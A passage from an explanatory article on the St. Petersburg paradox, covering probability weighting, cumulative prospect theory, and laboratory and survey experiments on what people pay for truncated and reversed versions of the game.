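Under either rule, the paradox returns if the prizes are 4^n, because the prizes grow by the same factor as the weights shrink, so every term is again constant. If utility is unbounded, Menger's method restores the paradox under any rule that leaves every weight above zero, because the prizes can grow fast enough to offset the weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak recognizes this and also needs Smith's principle that some probabilities are negligible.

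Changing the probabilities can also regain the paradox, as Seidl argues. Take a player with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and no other wealth, who values the game with prizes of $2^n at $4. Suppose this player now gives the successive prizes weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, following the formula 1/(n(n + 1)). These weights add up to 1, like the true probabilities, but they shrink much more slowly, and the tenth is 1/110 instead of 1/1,024. The utility of the nth prize is 0.693n, so the total is

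0.693 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which is infinite. No such weights can do this to a bounded utility function.

### Cumulative prospect theory

The most influential theory of probability weighting makes the paradox worse. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory in 1992 to describe how people actually choose, including their tendency to overweight small probabilities. Like Buchak's theory, it weights the probability of winning at least a given prize. The usual version for gains gives a prize x a utility of x^α and uses the weighting function

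w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and γ at 0.61. With these values, a player treats a 1 in 1,024 chance of a prize as if it were about 1 in 70.

To value the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2^n, note that the chance of winning at least the nth prize is 2^(1−n) and the chance of winning more is 2^(−n). The decision weight of the nth prize is therefore w(2^(1−n)) − w(2^(−n)). For very small p the denominator of w is almost 1, so w(p) is close to p^γ and the weight is close to

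(2^γ − 1) × 2^(−γn).

The utility of the prize is 2^(αn), so each later term is about 2^(α−γ) times the one before. By the ratio test, the value is finite if α is below γ and infinite if α is above γ. It is also infinite if they are equal, because the terms then approach a positive constant. The 1992 estimates give a ratio of 2^0.27, or about 1.21, so the value is infinite.

Blavatskyy (2005), in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, derived this condition and compared it with estimates from eight studies. Only two studies found a utility exponent below the weighting exponent. Blavatskyy notes that one could impose the condition when estimating the theory, but doubts whether the restricted version would still describe other choices better than rival theories do.

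The problem can arise even when the expected value is finite. In ordinary expected utility theory, a player whose utility rises ever more slowly always gives a finite value to a game with a finite expected value. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, proved that cumulative prospect theory can give such a game an infinite value. If the prizes are 1.7^n dollars, for example, the expected value of the coin game is $5.67. But with the 1992 estimates, the ratio of successive terms in the theory's sum approaches 1.7^0.88/2^0.61, or about 1.05, so the sum is infinite.

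Limiting the bank doesn't produce a sensible price either. Sejdiu (2019), working with Maik Dierkes, calculated in *Paradoxes, Prices, and Preferences* that a player with the 1992 estimates would pay about $2,900 for a game whose largest prize is $2^30, about $1 billion, although its expected value is $31.

Rieger and Wang propose a different weighting function. The trouble comes from the steepness of w near zero, where halving a small probability reduces its weight by much less than half. They replace w with a cubic polynomial that has a finite slope there. In one version,

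w(p) = 2p³ − 3p² + 2p,

so very small probabilities count about double but halving them also halves their weight. The weighting exponent is effectively 1, and any utility exponent below 1 is low enough. With α at 0.88, the original game has a certainty equivalent of about $29. That is finite, although still high for a game that pays $2 half the time. Rieger and Wang guarantee a finite value only for games with a finite expected value, and prizes of 4^n make this one infinite again.

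The repair also conflicts with some of the evidence that motivated probability weighting. When people choose between a chance p of $3,000 and half that chance of $6,000, they tend to take the likelier $3,000 when p is 0.9, but the $6,000 when p is 0.002. In the usual version of the theory, when p is tiny, the value of the riskier option divided by that of the safer one is 2^(α−γ). The same ratio determines whether the St. Petersburg game has a finite price. It must be above 1 to explain the riskier choice and below 1 to make the price finite. Sejdiu and Dierkes prove that, if the choice can involve very large prizes, no continuous utility and weighting functions can explain both the riskier choice and a finite price.

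They recommend a weighting function that jumps at zero, such as w(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p for every probability strictly between 0 and 1. With a utility exponent of 0.7, this function gives the endless game a price of about $6. But the jump adds 0.1 to the weight of the best prize, however improbable. The endless game has no best prize, so the extra weight disappears. If the game stops at a prize of $2^30, the same player would pay about $40 million for this shorter and worse game, which makes the solution hard to accept.

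### Whether these are bounds in disguise

Seidl's verdict that the proposed solutions are disguised attempts to justify bounded utility fits the finite bank well. If the bank has 2^24 coins and pays all it has when it owes more, the eighteenth-century game is worth 13 coins, the same as under Cramer's cap on utility at that sum. The bank also limits the value of any other game it could offer, whatever the prizes. Nobody can win more than the bank has, which is the kind of reason that Seidl finds missing. But the bank limits only what the player can receive, and the player may still want more without limit.

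A probability threshold fits the verdict less well. Under Buffon's general threshold, the largest prize that counts in the eighteenth-century game is 4,096 coins. With Menger's prizes of e^(2^n), it is e^8192 coins, a number with more than 3,500 digits. The implied cap therefore depends on the game's prizes, unlike a bound on utility, which is fixed. Even with the threshold, a player with logarithmic utility would pay about 440,000 coins for Menger's version.

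That price is finite, as it is for every game with finite prizes. Fewer than 10,000 outcomes can each have a probability above 1/10,000, so the player adds up finitely many terms. This avoids the paradox even if utility is unbounded, so Seidl's claim that only bounded utility functions avoid it holds only if no positive probability counts as zero. Someone who objects to thresholds has to object to the choices they lead to, as Isaacs and Pruss do.

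Probability weighting that leaves every weight positive does not fit the verdict at all. It doesn't limit how much a prize can contribute, so the paradox returns when the prizes are made large enough. Seidl could answer that such weighting works in every case only if utility is bounded, and Rieger and Wang list a bounded utility function among the possible remedies. But the bound is then a separate assumption that the weighting does not justify.

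## What experiments show about how people value the game

When Cramer remarked that no sensible person would give 20 coins for the game, he made one claim about what people would pay and another about what it is sensible to pay. Experiments can test only the first. If everyone in a laboratory offers $2, a theory that predicts offers of $20 describes their behavior badly. But the theory might still be right about what they ought to offer, because people make mistakes.

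The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that risk aversion, the preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same expected value, may well explain why people offer so little for the game. But it objects that risk aversion cannot be a general rule of rational choice, because some people are not risk-averse and some enjoy risk.

### Why laboratories shorten the game

Nobody can credibly offer the original game for real money, because the prize might exceed everything the experimenter owns. A low bid might therefore show only that the player doubts the experimenter could pay.

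A truncated game, which the French mathematician Alexis Fontaine proposed in 1764, avoids this problem because the experimenter can afford the largest prize and the expected value is finite. Researchers can test whether people will pay the expected value and how much more they offer when the game gets longer.

*On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* (Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt, 2008) describes a 2007 experiment at the University of Magdeburg in which thirty people could buy nine truncated games with their own money. The games allowed from one to nine tosses. Each paid 2^n euros if heads first appeared on toss n, and nothing if it never appeared. Each fee was 25 cents below the game's expected value, so anyone who maximized expected value would have bought all nine. A random draw decided which of each person's nine decisions counted.

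| Maximum number of tosses | Fee | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.75 | 87% |
| 2 | €1.75 | 87% |
| 3 | €2.75 | 80% |
| 4 | €3.75 | 63% |
| 5 | €4.75 | 53% |
| 6 | €5.75 | 43% |
| 7 | €6.75 | 27% |
| 8 | €7.75 | 20% |
| 9 | €8.75 | 17% |

Twenty-six of the thirty people refused at least one game. The average profit is 25 cents in every game, but the risk grows with the number of tosses. In the one-toss game, the buyer pays 75 cents for an even chance of winning €2. In the nine-toss game, the buyer pays €8.75 and makes a profit about one time in eight. People therefore depart from expected value even when the games are finite and every prize is affordable.

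### The median rule

The psychologist Michel Treisman suggested that people estimate how long the game will last, which is two tosses on average, and value the game at the prize for ending on the second toss, rather than calculating an average prize. This "expectation heuristic" gives 2 coins in the eighteenth-century version and 4 in the modern one. Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that experts and novices made bids consistent with the heuristic, although the bids were hypothetical.

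In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Michael Platt proposed a similar rule, that people value the game at its median. The median is the value that divides the outcomes into two equally likely halves. In the eighteenth-century version, which Hayden and Platt used, the player has a 1/2 chance of winning $1 and a 1/2 chance of winning $2 or more, so any amount from $1 to $2 divides the outcomes equally. By convention, the median is the midpoint, $1.50. With the modern prizes of $2^n, the median is $3.

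One week before the bidding, Hayden and Platt gave 20 students $5 or $10 so that the money would feel like their own. The students then bid to play one real round of the untruncated game, and their median bid was $1.75. Another 200 people in an online survey and 20 students made hypothetical bids. The median of these 220 bids was $1.50, and slightly more than half were below $2, twice the smallest prize, although one person offered $50,000.

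They also varied the game in the survey:

- **Length.** Truncating the game at 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 tosses changes its expected value from $2.50 to $8.50 but leaves the median at $1.50. The median bids were all $1.50 or $2.
- **Stakes.** When Hayden and Platt changed the smallest prize and scaled the others to match, bids changed in proportion.
- **Repetition.** People offered more per game for 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds than for one.

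The median rule can explain the effect of repetition. In 1,000 rounds, about 500 pay $1, 250 pay $2, 125 pay $4 and so on. Each group contributes about $500, and there are about ten groups because each is half the size of the one before, so a typical average is around $5 a round. A longer series is more likely to include a very large prize, so its median average payout is higher.

Hayden and Platt argue that diminishing utility predicts the opposite, a lower value per game as the number of games rises, but this is not always true. A player with Cramer's square-root utility and no other wealth values one eighteenth-century game at 2.91 coins, but two games together at 6.80, or 3.40 each, because a good result in one can make up for a bad result in the other. The effect of repetition therefore does not rule out Cramer's theory.

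The median rule also fails in the Magdeburg experiment. Every game with two or more tosses has a median of exactly €2, because the extra chance of winning nothing lowers the median to the smallest prize. Someone who followed the rule would have refused to pay €2.75 for the three-toss game, but 80% of the participants paid it.

Participants' explanations only loosely support the idea that people value the game by its median. Hayden and Platt put 105 of 254 comments in a category for the median or the chance of a particular outcome. This was by far the largest category apart from irrelevant remarks. But their example of it comes from someone who offered $8 because that gave a 12.5% chance of at least breaking even, so this person was thinking about probabilities but not about the median.

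### When longer games stop attracting higher bids

Neugebauer varied the largest prize to find out which outcomes people take into account. All three studies used the eighteenth-century prizes, starting at €1, and the truncated games paid the maximum if heads did not appear within the allowed number of tosses.

The first study, in Hannover in 2007, collected bids from 137 economics students playing with their own money. The highest bidder won the right to play and paid the second-highest bid, which gave students a reason to bid what the game was worth to them. The largest prize was €250, €1,000 or €10,000, or had no limit. In the unlimited game, Neugebauer showed the students a bag of money and, in the paper's words, "gambled for the universe". The median bids ranged only from €1.50 to €2.01, and bids for the unlimited game were not significantly higher than for the others.

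In the second study, 361 people in a Hannover student restaurant were asked for the most they would pay. The third study was a repeat of the auction with about 230 students in Granada.

| Largest prize | Expected value | Median offer, Hannover | Median bid, Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €2.63 | €1.00 | – |
| €16 | €3.00 | €2.00 | €1.10 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €3.00 | €1.58 |
| €50 | €3.78 | €3.00 | – |
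| €64 | €4.00 | – | €1.50 |
| €100 | €4.28 | €3.00 | – |
| €128 | €4.50 | – | €1.94 |
| €1,000 or €1,024 | about €6 | €3.00 | €2.00 |

In both places, bids rose when the largest prize went from €16 to €32, but did not rise significantly beyond that. Neugebauer concludes that people ignore outcomes with a probability below 1/32, the threshold Nicolas Bernoulli used. Neugebauer also considers whether people get no more pleasure from winning more than €32, or doubt that the experimenter can pay more, and reasonably finds both explanations implausible at so low a sum.

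The Magdeburg results fit this threshold only loosely. A buyer who ignores probabilities below 1/32 values every game of five or more tosses at €5, and so should accept the five-toss game at €4.75 and refuse the six-toss game at €5.75. The majority choices matched this prediction, but the share of buyers fell only from 53% to 43%. Four of the thirty people bought every game, so at most twelve can have made both predicted choices.

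Ordinary diminishing utility, with no bound and no threshold, also predicts that bids will nearly stop rising as the largest prize grows. If utility is the square root of money, as Cramer proposed, and the player has no other wealth, raising the largest prize from €32 to €1,024 raises the value of the game only from €2.50 to €2.84. The studies were too small to detect a difference of 34 cents reliably. Neugebauer calculates that each comparison between the longer games had less than an even chance of detecting a small effect. Neugebauer's figure for the combined tests is 98.6%, but it assumes that the tests are independent, and several use the same group of participants.

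The bids are also noisy. In an earlier session with 115 first-year students, the median bid was below €1 in every group, although every player was certain to win at least €1. Neugebauer left that session out of the analysis. Of Hayden and Platt's 220 hypothetical bids, 40 were below the smallest prize. No sensible theory of value explains a bid below the guaranteed minimum. In the restaurant, 99 people said the game was worth €5 or more to them, but only 19 of them bought it when offered it at that price. Nine MBA students in Rome bid a median of €6, more than the expected value, for a game with a largest prize of €100.

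A much larger survey suggests the opposite. Mattalia (2025), in *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution*, asked 1,465 students in Turin what they would pay for three games. The first paid €1, €2, €3 and so on, and the students offered €2.09 on average, against an expected value of €2. The second had the original game's doubling prizes but paid nothing after seven tails. The average offer was €3.08, a little below the expected value of €3.50. The third was the original game, without a limit, and the average offer was €5.08.

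Removing the limit affects only what happens after seven tails, which has a probability of 1/128. People who ignored probabilities below 1/32 would not have paid more for this, yet the average offer rose by €2. Mattalia nevertheless concludes that the students treated these probabilities as zero. The increase is weak evidence against Neugebauer, because the questions were hypothetical, a few very high answers could have raised the average, and Mattalia did no statistical tests. The students also answered the three questions in order, which probably encouraged them to give a higher number for the third than for the second. Still, the survey does not seem to support the idea that they ignored small probabilities.

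### Turning the prizes into losses

Reversing the game, so that the player receives a sure benefit and the coin determines a loss, gives a sharper test. The economists Eike Kroll and Bodo Vogt, whose waiting-time experiment Neugebauer cites, worked with colleagues on versions of this kind.

In the version with money, fifteen German students could accept n euros to play a game of up to n tosses. If heads first appeared on toss i, they had to pay back 2^i euros, out of their own pockets if necessary. The expected gain is zero for every n, but someone who ignores probabilities below 1/32 should prefer the longer games. In the nine-toss game, this player receives €9, expects to pay back €5 and disregards the 1 in 512 chance of owing €512. If students ignore such small probabilities, refusals should fall as the number of tosses rises.

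The share who refused rose instead, from 40% for one toss to 47% for two and 67% for three, and it kept rising in the longer games, much as it had in Magdeburg. However, the sample is so small that 40% of it is only six people.

The other version replaced money with time spent in a laboratory cabin without a phone or a book. Of the 86 students involved, 50 started with a wait of either 10 or 45 minutes. Those 50 could shorten the wait by n minutes if they played a game that added 2^i minutes when heads first appeared on toss i. Refusals again rose with n. None of the 25 students who started with 10 minutes agreed to play all nine games.

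The remaining 36 students chose between pairs of gambles on waiting time, and 27 of them were risk-seeking. If the players had the same attitude, they should have welcomed the longer games, so risk aversion would not explain their refusals either. But the researchers measured risk attitude and play in different people. The stakes were also much smaller for the 36 students, who chose among waits of 5 to 60 minutes, while the nine-toss game could add more than eight hours. Someone willing to risk an hour's wait to avoid a half-hour one might well be more careful about risking the whole day.

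Neugebauer suggests that people who stand to lose may ignore only probabilities much smaller than 1/32. The paper quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought it reasonable to ignore the small chance of finding a dollar on the way to work, but not the small chance of a great disaster. The suggestion is sensible, but it gives up a single threshold. If people ignore a 1 in 64 chance of a prize but worry about a 1 in 512 chance of a loss, what they ignore depends on the outcome as well as its probability. Caution about risks that grow with each toss explains the refusals in both the ordinary and the reversed games more simply.

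### From what people pay to what they should pay

Several of these researchers also argue that low offers are correct. Hayden and Platt write that the original game's expected value is undefined rather than infinite, so no bid conflicts with theory and there is no paradox. Even if that is true, it cannot justify the low bids for their truncated games. The 15-toss version has a well-defined expected value of $8.50, and people still offered no more than about $2. The median is also not a good general guide to choice, since it values a 49% chance of a million dollars at zero.

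Mattalia argues from a simulation that the students were right. Over as many as a million games, play lasted about two tosses on average, so people who expect a short game and offer a few euros are not behaving paradoxically. But the length of the game cannot determine its price, because the students offered less than half as much for Mattalia's game with prizes of €1, €2, €3 and so on, which lasts exactly as long as the original.

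The average simulated payoff also depends on how many games one plays. Buffon had a child play 2,048 games in the eighteenth century, found an average prize of 4.9 coins and concluded that about 5 was a fair price. Mattalia's million games, with the same prizes in euros, paid an average of €11.14. A seller who charged the students' average offer of €5.08 for each of those million games would have lost an average of about €6 per game, even though roughly seven in eight buyers would have lost money.
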